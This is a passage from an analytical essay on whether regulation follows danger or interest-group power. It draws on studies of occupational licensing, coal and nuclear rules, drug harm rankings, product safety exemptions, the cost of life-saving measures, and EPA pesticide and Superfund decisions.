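The public interest account also predicts that states would license the most dangerous jobs first, then move to less dangerous ones. It fits less well if they also licensed jobs where a licence wasn't worth its cost. Connecticut regulates many occupations and Colorado few, and the average criticality of regulated jobs is lower in states that regulate more of them.

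### Associations and newcomers

To measure organisation, Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine professions: accountants, architects, civil engineers, dentists, lawyers, pharmacists, physicians, nurses and real estate brokers. These professions include about a fifth of all licensed workers today. Because the associations formed at different times in different states, the researchers could use an event study. They tracked whether each state regulated the profession in any of the three ways, year by year before and after its association was founded, and compared it with states where the association had not been founded.

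The researchers compared nurses in one state with nurses in other states in the same year, so nationwide changes in nursing cannot explain the result. They also adjusted for the number of people in the occupation, the state's population and urban share, and which party governed. Regulation became over 20 percentage points more likely within five years of an association's founding, and the effect then levelled off. In the years just before the founding, the chance of regulation was not rising any faster than elsewhere.

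The researchers had founding dates for 61 national associations and found no jump in state licensing laws when they formed, which makes sense if state legislators respond mainly to people in their own state. The effect of state associations was largest for accountants, nurses and pharmacists. It was smaller for physicians and lawyers, many of whose associations were much older than modern licensing laws, and there was none for civil engineers. This exception fits the interest group account quite well, because the American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states.

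The flat trend beforehand does not rule out that practitioners may have founded associations because they had already decided to seek a law. The Maryland nurses' association wrote in 1906 that registration had been the main early work of all the state nursing societies, and that 12 of the 21 had already won it. If a scandal or a wave of new competitors led nurses to organise and legislators to act in the same year, the event study would attribute the whole effect to the association. The nurses also fit poorly with Olson's idea that lobbying is a by-product of groups that people join for other reasons, since these societies seem to have formed largely to get a law.

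Competition from newcomers is a second measure of what practitioners stood to gain from licensing. In theory, incumbents should press harder for a licence when many newcomers enter their trade. Between 1870 and 1940 many newcomers were immigrants, but the number who took up a trade in a state also depended on local demand and the state's rules. The researchers therefore predicted that number from two older patterns. Immigrants tended to settle where people from their country already lived, and to enter the trades their compatriots practised in other states. For example, most foreign-born barbers in 1900 were Italian or German, so a wave of Italian arrivals would predict more new barbers in states with large Italian communities.

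One additional predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years, enough to double an all-native trade, raised the chance of regulation by about 11 percentage points and the chance of a licence by about 13. One newcomer for every ten native workers would add only about one point. Over ten years, the estimate for the larger inflow falls to between 2 and 3 points. The direction is still what the interest group account predicts, and other evidence supports that account. Predicted inflows turned into actual ones much less often after a state had regulated the trade. Many early laws also required American citizenship, which is hard to defend as a test of competence.

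Some influences on occupational regulation fit neither the interest group explanation nor the risk explanation. Before 1940, a state was more than twice as likely to regulate an occupation in a given year if all its neighbours already did. Since 1980, regulation has been more likely under unified Democratic government and less likely under unified Republican government. Occupations with more practitioners in a state also got rules earlier, especially before 1940. The researchers attribute this to the fixed cost of setting up a licensing board, which is easier to justify for a large trade. But a large trade also has more votes, so this result could also reflect political power.

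### Why a justified licence can go too far

In 1952 the Council of State Governments told a possibly apocryphal story about a governor who asked tradesmen seeking a licence whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly. Their spokesman replied that they were "interested in a little of each." Carollo and colleagues build a model that includes both motives. As in Grossman and Helpman's model, the politician gives extra weight to organised groups. The licence is a period of compulsory training, which raises pay in two ways. The time it takes keeps some people out of the job, which reduces the supply of workers. If customers value the training, demand also rises.

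The invented figures below show why this produces too much training. They assume that each extra month of training costs a new entrant 2 percent of earnings but is worth less to customers than the month before. They also assume that supply and demand respond equally to pay, so pay rises by the average of the month's cost to entrants and its value to customers. Existing practitioners are exempt from the training, as most licensing laws allow at least in part.

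| Month of required training | Added value to customers | Cost to a new entrant | Rise in pay | New entrant's net gain | Exempt practitioner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Third | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | −0.5% | 1.5% |

A politician who cared only about the general welfare would stop at the second month, where the value of the training equals its cost. Exempt practitioners gain from a third month because it raises their pay and costs them nothing. If the politician gives their association any extra weight, the requirement will go past the second month. This can happen even in a job that ought to have a licence, because the first month is worth requiring. The result would reverse if training cost association members more than it cost the average worker, but the researchers expect that to be rare.

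In the model, even a politician who ignored the public would license risky jobs more heavily, because customers will pay more for training that protects them, and that gives practitioners more to gain from a licence. The 7-point effect therefore doesn't prove that legislators care about danger, since it could arise because associations want stricter rules where danger makes those rules more profitable. But if this is how risk affects the law, the interests of practitioners and the public overlap a good deal, and the two accounts differ mostly over the last few months of training.

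### Comparing the two effects

The 20 points are for going from no association to having one, while the 7 points are for one standard deviation of criticality, so they do not show that organisation matters three times as much as risk. Which effect looks larger depends on the size of the difference in risk. A job that scored three standard deviations higher on criticality, slightly more than the gap between barbers and surgeons in the survey answers, would be about 21 points more likely to have regulation.

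The two estimates also come from different comparisons. The risk estimate covers 770 occupations and relates each one's risk score to whether a state regulated it in 2020. It does not account for how well organised each occupation is, so some of the 7 points may be due to associations, since jobs like medicine are both risky and well organised. The association estimate covers nine professions and compares each one only across states. Nursing is about as risky in Ohio as in Indiana, so this comparison cannot measure the effect of risk.

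The estimates suggest that risk helps predict which jobs states will regulate, and the founding of a professional association helps predict when. Nearly all states eventually regulated each of the nine professions, so for these the associations mainly led states to pass laws sooner. Nobody knows whether an association would have had the same effect for a low-risk trade that most states don't regulate. Finding out would require association founding dates for hundreds of occupations, both risky and harmless, and a single analysis that included risk and founding dates. The evidence so far suggests that risk and interest group power both matter, but it doesn't show which matters more.

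### Hairdressers and ambulance crews

Barbers and cosmetologists are the clearest exceptions to the link between risk and regulation. Their work is less critical and less complex than average, but every state licenses them. The history in the Institute for Justice's *Gatekeeping Benefits Gatekeepers* suggests why. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, barbers' unions sought licences to restrict competition from discount barbers and from graduates of barber colleges, who had skipped the long apprenticeship under union members. The unions warned of unsanitary barbers, but the institute cites research that they deliberately overstated the danger and that prices rose after licensing. But barbers score high on contact with the public, so a risk that the criticality measure misses may explain part of the exception.

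Training requirements show the same mismatch. The third edition of the Institute for Justice's *License to Work* (2022) compares 102 lower-income occupations with entry-level emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who treat patients in ambulances. The averages below come from its chapter *Questionable Burdens*, with required education and experience converted into calendar days.

| Occupation | Average days of required education and experience |
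|---|---|
| Emergency medical technician | 36 |
| Manicurist | 85 |
| Makeup artist | 128 |
| Shampooer | 207 |
| Cosmetologist | 342 |

Of the 102 occupations, 71 have heavier average requirements than EMTs. According to the R Street Institute, every state licenses both EMTs and cosmetologists, so the gap between their requirements does not come from comparing strict states with lenient ones. Some of the required training has little to do with the job. For example, seven states make shampooers qualify as full cosmetologists.

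Days of training are a poor measure of stringency, however. They leave out exams, which can keep out more people than a long course does. In 2016, 65 percent of candidates failed Florida's exam for fire alarm contractors, and 75 percent failed the one for residential construction contractors. EMTs also follow set protocols under a doctor's supervision, so training is only one of several controls on their work. The institute's conclusion that the other jobs are overregulated depends on its belief that EMTs are not underregulated, and a reader who thinks 36 days is too short for ambulance work could reject that conclusion without disputing the table's figures.

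Comparing the same job in different states avoids some of these problems. Rhode Island requires commercial heating and cooling contractors to first work for eight years under a licensed contractor, while five states require no education or experience. For 51 of the 102 occupations, the gap between the strictest and most lenient states is more than 1,000 days. The danger of a badly installed boiler cannot vary that much between states, so at least some states have the wrong requirement, though the gaps don't show whether the strict or the lenient ones are mistaken.

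Official reviews of proposed licences come closer to an independent standard because the reviewers are not members of the trade. In some states, officials conduct a "sunrise review" of a proposal before the legislature decides. The Institute for Justice reports that officials declined to endorse licensing in most of these reviews, including reviews of 13 of the 102 occupations. They may have set too high a standard for licensing.

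### Does licensing improve quality?

If licences mainly protected the public, licensed workers should do better or safer work, but findings differ on whether they do. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists research that found a benefit from licensing midwives, none from licensing accountants, and mixed results for dentists. One study of real estate found fewer consumer complaints under stricter licensing, and another found no difference. The institute reads most of the evidence as showing little gain in quality or safety, but it also calls this research sparse.

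Online platforms have made larger comparisons possible. Researchers used Uber trip records, including passenger ratings and sensor data on driving, to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers in the New York area and in Houston, which had dropped its licence. According to CLEAR's *Research*, a summary by an association of licensing regulators, they found no consistent gain in service or safety from licensing. *Study*, by American Experiment, a think tank that favours deregulation, describes similar results from a website for hiring home improvement workers. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more returning customers. Reviews are a weak test of safety, however, because customers can rate an electrician's punctuality but won't see a bad connection behind the wall.

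*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives a broader estimate, based on occupations that some states license and others do not. For example, dispensing opticians, who fit glasses to a prescription, need a licence in 21 states and none in the other 29. The paper uses a national survey to compare the licensed share of workers in each occupation and state with pay, hours and employment. Licensing all workers in an occupation, rather than none, raised hourly pay by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cut employment by 29 percent.

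They inferred quality from spending. If customers valued the extra training more than it cost them, they would spend more on the occupation in total. Customers appeared to spend slightly less, though the estimate is imprecise. They were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase, and higher pay covered about 60 percent of what the training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the value that the occupation creates for workers and customers by about 12 percent. Workers bore 70 percent of that loss, but existing practitioners often escape the new requirements, so the cost falls on people who enter later or never do. This helps explain why trades campaign for licensing.

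The headline estimate is less certain than it looks. The customers' share of the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. When the paper compares only similar occupations in the same state, the fall in employment shrinks to about 8 percent and also becomes indistinguishable from zero. The paper acknowledges that the reasons states differ are not fully understood. If a state licenses a trade because of something else about its market, the comparison would mix the effect of that factor with the effect of licensing. The method also leaves out harm to bystanders and assumes that customers judge risks correctly. The paper calculates that the benefit to bystanders would have to be about as large as the benefit to customers to reverse the result, and considers that implausible for these jobs.

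None of this applies directly to doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas instead extrapolated from their finding that customers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. The trend implies that a licence raises what customers will pay by about 50 percent in occupations that every state licenses, enough to make licensing beneficial on balance, and not at all in occupations that no state licenses. Carollo and colleagues found that criticality, complexity and contact with the public explain about 30 percent of the differences between occupations in these estimates. So states tend to license the jobs where a licence is worth most, and the benefit of licensing is doubtful mostly in jobs that some states license and others don't.

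Medicine may still fit the model's prediction of a justified licence that goes too far. The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, accepts the case for regulating doctors but thinks the profession has also used regulation to limit its numbers. Between 1980 and 2025 the American population grew by 50 percent and the population over 64 by 140 percent, while first-year places at medical schools that award the MD grew by 34 percent. In 2025 those schools had 2.3 applicants for every place. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures can't show how much of the shortfall the profession's influence caused. School places depend on funding as well as rules, and the enrolment figures leave out doctors who trained at other kinds of school or abroad.

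## Comparisons of measured danger and legal control across industries

Writers who doubt that legal control matches danger often compare industries. They point out that coal power kills more people than nuclear power but faces lighter rules, and that alcohol is legal while less harmful drugs are not. They also note that American product safety law exempts tobacco and firearms, and that agencies would spend very different sums to save a year of life.

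These four cases are famous because the law seems not to match the danger, so they are not a random sample. Few people write about cases where the two match, such as the strict control of explosives or the light control of bookshelves. If rules matched danger for 950 of 1,000 activities, the 50 exceptions would still fill a book, and its readers could not tell whether there were 50 exceptions or 500. The licensing data avoid this problem because they include 770 occupations whether or not their rules look odd. Without a similar list of industries, we can learn from these cases how legal control differs from danger, but not how often it does.

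In each case it matters which groups had organised on each side, whether the interest group account would have predicted the result, and whether the rules themselves could explain a good safety record.

### Coal and nuclear power

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03, counting accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, so supplying a town of that size would cause about 25 deaths a year with coal, or one every 33 years with nuclear power.

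The nuclear figure is 2,747 deaths, 433 from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from the 2011 Fukushima accident, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. Researchers dispute Chernobyl's toll, but even if it were 60,000, the nuclear rate would be about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a thirtieth of coal's. Nuclear power would have had to kill about 2.4 million people to match coal's rate.

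The coal figure comes from a 2007 paper on European plants, which have strict pollution controls. Newer research on air pollution implies a world average four to nine times higher, between 93 and 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. Deaths are only part of the harm. Coal emits more than a hundred times as much greenhouse gas as nuclear power, and the response to Chernobyl cost an estimated $68 billion and took up 22 percent of Belarus's national budget in 1991.

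American law nevertheless controls reactors more tightly than coal plants. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes six to seven years to approve a plant, and that regulators often add requirements after construction has begun. It cites an estimate by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, that regulation costs the average nuclear plant about $60 million a year. Coal plants need permits that limit their pollution, which can also be expensive, but no federal commission licenses them for safety as the NRC licenses reactors. The Clean Air Act of 1970 also exempted existing plants from its national standards for new plants unless they were modified, so many old coal plants ran for decades under looser limits.

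Nuclear power is a hard case for the interest group account. In the 1950s the industry was wealthy, compact and close to the government. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it, and in 1957 Congress capped its liability for accidents. Stigler's theory implies that such an industry should have kept its privileges, but Congress split up the commission in 1974, and the industry's rules became much heavier. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied this reversal and called such changes "subsystem collapse" in a 1991 article, which Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*. They meant that outsiders who don't support an industry gain a real say in policies that its allies used to settle among themselves.

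Some opponents of nuclear power were a concentrated interest. In the 1960s coal companies, miners' unions, railroads and coal-burning utilities formed the National Coal Policy Council, which fought federal support for nuclear power. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club joined the opposition in the mid-1970s. According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), many leading environmentalists openly preferred coal, at least as a temporary fuel.

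Coal interests had organised long before the first reactor, so they count as powerful by the definition used for the AI predictions. When both sides are powerful, the interest group account predicts a compromise that varies with each side's strength. International evidence partly supports this. Makarin and colleagues studied the 34 countries that have ever had reactors and found that growth in the number of reactors slowed after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. But countries with plenty of coal or gas also had less need for reactors, regardless of lobbying.

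Makarin and colleagues also linked campaign donations from fossil fuel companies to votes on nuclear bills in Congress between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's votes across election cycles, so a lasting dislike of nuclear power cannot explain the results. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for the nuclear industry when they received more fossil fuel money. Afterwards, members voted for the industry less often and against it more often when they received more of this money, especially on close votes. Companies may have given money to members who had already changed their minds, in which case the donations did not cause the change.

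British evidence is less open to that objection, because mining unions officially sponsored some members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, those members became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, even compared with members sponsored by other unions. They did not speak more often about other safety issues, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

These results suggest that lobbying by rival interests became effective only after an accident frightened the public. The fossil fuel industry had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s, and for most of that time the number of reactors grew anyway. If lobbying strength were all that mattered, the accident should have made little difference.

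The American decline also began before Chernobyl. Utilities ordered no reactors between 1978 and the end of the century, and they cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. The number in operation kept rising into the 1980s because older orders took years to complete. Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors, so their measure dates the break in the trend later than the decisions that caused it.

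Cost is a simpler explanation for the stall in American nuclear construction. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* attributes the stall mainly to the expense of building reactors, and notes that only three have come online in three decades. But regulation accounts for some of that expense. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This is consistent with local opposition raising costs, although the paper calls its findings only suggestive.

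Strict rules probably explain part of nuclear power's low death rate. The 0.03 figure already includes Chernobyl, a reactor with critical design flaws, but without licensing there might have been more such accidents. Matching coal's death rate would have taken about 40 accidents between 1965 and 2021 that each killed 60,000 people, or one every 17 months. Licensing could therefore explain the whole gap only if unlicensed reactors were extraordinarily dangerous. A government that also feared having to evacuate a whole region could still justify much stricter rules for reactors than it could from death rates alone.

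Coal is better evidence that law does not follow danger alone. European coal plants cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour even with strict controls, and most of the victims are bystanders who breathe the smoke, the people the law should protect under the public interest account. Tight control of reactors may also have caused deaths. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn against taking that number literally, and it does not subtract the harm from accidents that may not have happened because there were fewer reactors. The slowdown also kept older reactors, which have more accidents, running past their planned retirement.

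American reactor rules are loosening. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of them in May 2025. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier to license commercial designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised and tested. It has also proposed a wider overhaul (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). In November it announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on novel or safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

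Nuclear power has also gained wealthy new supporters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft want reactors to supply electricity for AI, according to the Roosevelt Institute. The interest group account predicts that rules will loosen once such customers appear, but a government that wanted more low-carbon power might also loosen them.

### Drug harms and drug law

British law puts illegal drugs into three classes, and class A carries the heaviest penalties. In *Drug harms in the UK*, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) tested whether the classes match how harmful the drugs are. A committee of specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria in a one-day meeting. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to other people, such as injury and crime. The most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100, and the committee then weighted the criteria by importance.

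| Drug | Overall harm score | Legal status in the UK in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Legal for adults |
| Heroin | 55 | Class A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | Class A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Legal for adults |
| Cannabis | 20 | Class B |
| Ecstasy | 9 | Class A |
| LSD | 7 | Class A |

The researchers concluded that their findings "correlate poorly with present UK drug classification", as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Alcohol the most harmful drug*. But the overall score does not measure how dangerous a drug is to each person who takes it. Alcohol scored 46 for harm to others and 26 for harm to users, so it ranks first partly because so many people drink. For harm to users alone, crack cocaine (37), heroin (34) and metamfetamine (32) rank above it. Dubljević (2018) reports in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* that supporters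 of the method admitted, in a later study of prescription opioids, that their scores are "not independent of prevalence of use".

The law therefore affects the scores. If heroin were as easy to buy as beer, more people would probably use it and its score would rise, so the ban may explain why it ranks below alcohol. A ban can also raise a drug's score, because users cannot check what they are buying and some commit crimes to pay for it. The ranking cannot separate these effects.

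Critics also doubt the experts' knowledge. Dubljević reports that the psychologist Andrew Parrott thinks panels overlooked some harms of ecstasy and khat, a stimulant leaf. Long-term khat chewing can lead to mouth cancer and addiction, yet an early British ranking placed khat last. Parrott also argues that alcohol scored high because of heavy drinkers. The weights, which set how much a crime counts relative to a death, are value judgements.

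Later rankings broadly agree with the British one, but not all of them are independent. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* compared five British, European, Australian and New Zealand rankings, and one senior author took part in all of them. A Dutch panel of 19 experts is a better check, and its results correlated at 0.87 with the first British ranking. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* reports that German addiction specialists also put alcohol among the most harmful drugs. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* reports that German drug users rated heroin, cocaine and amphetamines more harmful than alcohol, but still put alcohol above ecstasy, LSD and cannabis. Alcohol's place above several banned drugs therefore appears more robust than its first place, which depends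 on who does the scoring.

The interest group account predicts much of this pattern. Brewers, distillers and tobacco companies are organised, while sellers of illegal drugs can hardly lobby and their customers have little public sympathy. Dubljević notes that campaigners for the first American drug laws, such as the Harrison Act of 1914, exploited racist fears of Black, Mexican and Chinese users. Prescription opioids also fit, since drug companies promoted them heavily in the United States and the law treated them as safe until they caused an epidemic.

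However, brewers and distillers had also organised before 1920, and the United States still banned alcohol for 13 years. The millions of adults who drink are a diffuse interest, but they may protect alcohol better than its makers do. Governments may also leave a harmful drug legal because a ban would work badly. Experts who used a similar scoring method to compare policies preferred state control to prohibition for both cannabis and alcohol, the more harmful of the two. Prohibition scored 55 percent for alcohol and 5 percent for cannabis.

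### Products exempt from safety law

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury" from consumer products. The commission's founding act defines consumer products broadly but excludes cars and "tobacco and tobacco products". It also excludes firearms and ammunition, by referring to the goods that a federal tax covers.

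Exempting a product from one agency's rules is not a sign of favouritism if another agency does the same job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, other federal agencies generally regulate the products the Act excludes. Tobacco and firearms were exceptions in 1972.

| Exempt product | Federal agency with power over its safety |
|---|---|
| Cars | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
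| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Medicines | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Tobacco | None until 2009, then the FDA |
| Firearms | None for the design of most guns made in the United States |

Congress kept the exemptions when campaigners tried to get around them. In 1974 they petitioned the commission to ban handgun bullets and high-tar cigarettes under a separate law on hazardous substances. Federal judges ruled that the commission could consider both petitions, and in 1976 Congress removed its power over both products.

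The interest group account predicts this outcome. Tobacco companies and growers had large stakes, while most of the people smoking would later kill did not yet know that it would. Gun owners are numerous, which should have made them hard to organise, but the National Rifle Association taught marksmanship and ran shooting competitions long before it became a powerful lobby, much as Olson's by-product theory would suggest.

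Neither tobacco nor guns have a good safety record that could be credited to their rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking. Guns kill more than 40,000 a year, but most of those deaths are suicides and only about 500 are accidents, the kind of harm that a product safety agency usually tries to prevent. Requiring better locks or recalling a faulty pistol would not change the number of gun deaths much, so that number overstates the danger that the gun exemption leaves uncontrolled.

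No known cigarette design would have passed a strict safety test, so ordinary review could have led to a ban at a time when more than a third of adults smoked. Congress might reasonably have refused to let a new agency make that decision, but that concern cannot explain why it left cigarettes without any regulator for 37 years.

The 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco also forbade the agency to ban cigarettes completely. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while smaller rivals complained that its limits on advertising and new products would protect the largest brands. New tobacco products, including most e-cigarettes, need the FDA's authorisation, but cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 can stay on the market without it. Dubljević reports that experts using the drug harm method rated e-cigarettes at 5 percent of the harm of cigarettes. By that rating, the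 more dangerous product has the easier legal route. The difference can be defended on public interest grounds, because nobody knows the long-term effects of e-cigarettes and many teenagers have started using them.

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, as a kind of food. Unlike drug makers, supplement makers do not have to prove that a product is safe and effective before they sell it, although they must notify the FDA about most ingredients that were new after 1994. To remove a supplement, the agency generally has to show that it is unsafe. Supplement makers and health food shops campaigned for the law and urged their customers to write to Congress, while people whom a supplement might harm were not organised. This result also fits the interest group account.

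The danger is harder to judge. Most vitamin pills probably do little harm, and light rules may suit them. But makers did not have to report serious side effects until 2007, so earlier records are weak evidence of safety. The law can also be slow to act. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, an herb sold in weight-loss pills, in 1997 after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004.

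### The cost of saving a year of life

The cost of saving a year of life is in principle more informative than an accident record, because calculating it requires estimating how much harm would occur without the life-saving measure. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered published estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to limits on industrial chemicals. They divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it would save. The median was $42,000 per year of life overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. The differences between regulatory agencies were even larger.

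| Agency | Median cost per year of life saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7,600,000 |

If agencies aimed only to save as many years of life as possible for their money, they would all stop adding measures at about the same cost per year of life saved. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that shifting money to the most cost-effective ones would save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost.

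These figures seem to show that rules do not follow risk, but the interest group account does not predict the direction of the mismatch. Chemical companies, paper mills and copper smelters are concentrated interests, while the people harmed by pollution are scattered. If industry power kept rules light, the EPA's rules should have been weak and cheap to comply with. The environmental movement could explain the strict rules, as Wilson's entrepreneurial politics would suggest, but that explanation relies on publicity instead of the simple prediction that concentrated interests win.

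The law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that the figures do not describe actual regulation. She had an interest in the dispute, since she had opposed Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews federal rules, but her main point is easy to check against the original analyses. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 study were controls on toxic substances, and regulators had adopted none of them. The most expensive, a limit on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, was never formally proposed. The EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study.

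Reallocating money cannot save lives if nobody was spending it. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily, and that the follow-up study had assumed that only 20 of its 185 measures were not implemented at all. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls. Tengs also said that the two papers were not an analysis of the regulatory system, although Graham had used them in Congress to argue for regulatory reform.

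The estimates themselves also have problems. The 1995 study lists some measures more than once at very different costs, such as $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved for controlling arsenic at glass plants. It also discounts future years of life by 5 percent a year, which makes a year saved 42 years from now about eight times as expensive. This makes controls on cancer-causing substances look expensive, because cancer often takes decades to develop. Heinzerling objected to discounting, but many economists defend it, and an eightfold increase would not account for most of the gap between the EPA and the other agencies. The studies also count only deaths, which leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to wildlife.

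After Heinzerling's correction, the comparison supports different conclusions about interest groups. Most of the costliest measures failed, often because regulators thought the costs exceeded the benefits, as the public interest account would predict. But industry defeated some of them. The follow-up study included bans on 31 kinds of asbestos product. The EPA never adopted ten of these bans, and manufacturers challenged the rest. In 1991 a federal court overturned the challenged bans, partly because it disagreed with how the agency had weighed costs and benefits.

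## Studies of lobbying and its effect on regulators and legislators

The asbestos manufacturers won in open court, but most attempts to influence a regulator are harder to trace. Some researchers have therefore collected many similar decisions by one American agency and measured the risk and political pressure involved in each. They can then estimate how much each factor changed the outcome when the other stayed the same.

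### Pesticide bans

Pesticides suit this method because the law told the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits, and the agency published its estimates of both. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) covers 19 pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals and that the EPA reviewed between 1975 and 1989. The agency decided separately for each crop, for a total of 245 decisions, and banned the pesticide in 39 percent of them. Anyone could comment on a proposed decision, and the researchers recorded whether at least one environmental group, growers' organisation or academic had done so. Their summary in Resources, *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation* (1991), gives the size of the main effects.

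| Difference between two otherwise similar cases | Change in the chance of a ban |
|---|---|
| An environmental group comments | +49 points |
| The pesticide harms reproduction | +15 points |
| A ban would cost growers another $1 million in its first year | −1 point |
| An academic comments | −19 points |
| A growers' organisation comments | −27 points |

Greater danger made a ban more likely and greater losses to growers made it less likely, as the law intended. These results contradict the strongest version of the interest group claim. But comments still mattered after the researchers controlled for risks and losses. A comment from growers reduced the chance of a ban by about as much as an estimated $27 million in additional losses, while the average loss was only $9.1 million. This fits the moderate version of the claim, in which both risk and power affect regulation.

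The results fit Olson's theory less well. Environmental groups represent a scattered public, yet their comments had almost twice the effect of comments from growers, who had money at stake.

Some of the 49 points may be an effect of hazard. Environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endanger marine life, and once the model included comments, danger to marine life no longer had a detectable effect of its own. Groups may also comment mostly when the agency already leans their way, which would mean the estimates exaggerate their influence. Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee whom many people considered hostile to environmentalists, ran the EPA for two of these years. No environmental group commented on any of the 75 decisions the agency proposed under her, while half of all the growers' comments date from that time.

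The results leave out pesticide manufacturers, probably the most concentrated interest of all. Manufacturers commented on nearly every decision, so the researchers had almost no cases without them for comparison, and their financial stakes were trade secrets. The EPA also made the same decision on every crop for 14 of the 19 pesticides, so the 245 decisions provide much less evidence than 245 independent ones would.

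The study also found that the EPA acted as if preventing one cancer case among people who apply pesticides was worth $35 million in losses to growers, but preventing one among people who eat the food was worth only $60,000. Applicators are a small group who each face a large risk, while consumers are a huge group who each face a tiny one, so Olson's reasoning predicts a gap in this direction. Cropper and colleagues offer other explanations. Regulators may care more about people who face a high risk, or they may have discounted the estimates for consumers, which assumed the maximum legal residue on every crop.

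The $35 million figure also assumes that 10,000 people apply each pesticide to each crop. The paper estimates that the real number is between a few dozen and a few thousand, and the figure would be ten times as high with 1,000 applicators.

The EPA may have given more weight to consumers' risk since then. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a later University of Maryland thesis, covers 2,722 uses that the EPA reviewed again and finds that dietary risk influenced the agency's steps to reduce exposure. By then the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 had set a stricter safety standard for residues in food, which suggests that legislators can change how much risk counts.

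### Waste sites and new drugs

Evidence from hazardous waste comes closer to showing that regulation follows interest group power rather than risk. Superfund is the federal programme that has cleaned up toxic dumps since 1980, often at the expense of the companies that used them. The EPA sets a target for how much risk may remain at each site after the clean-up. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied these targets at 130 sites and concluded that they depended largely on political variables and on officials' biased perceptions of risk. Political factors also affected how much the agency spent to prevent each cancer case, most of all at the least efficient clean-ups.

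Officials showed signs of anchoring, or staying too close to the first figure they saw, and of judging a danger by how easily examples came to mind. They also treated a risk to people who might one day live on a site the same as a risk to people who already lived there. These biases fit neither the interest group account of regulation nor the risk account, because a regulator who misjudges danger will write rules that do not follow it, even if nobody lobbies.

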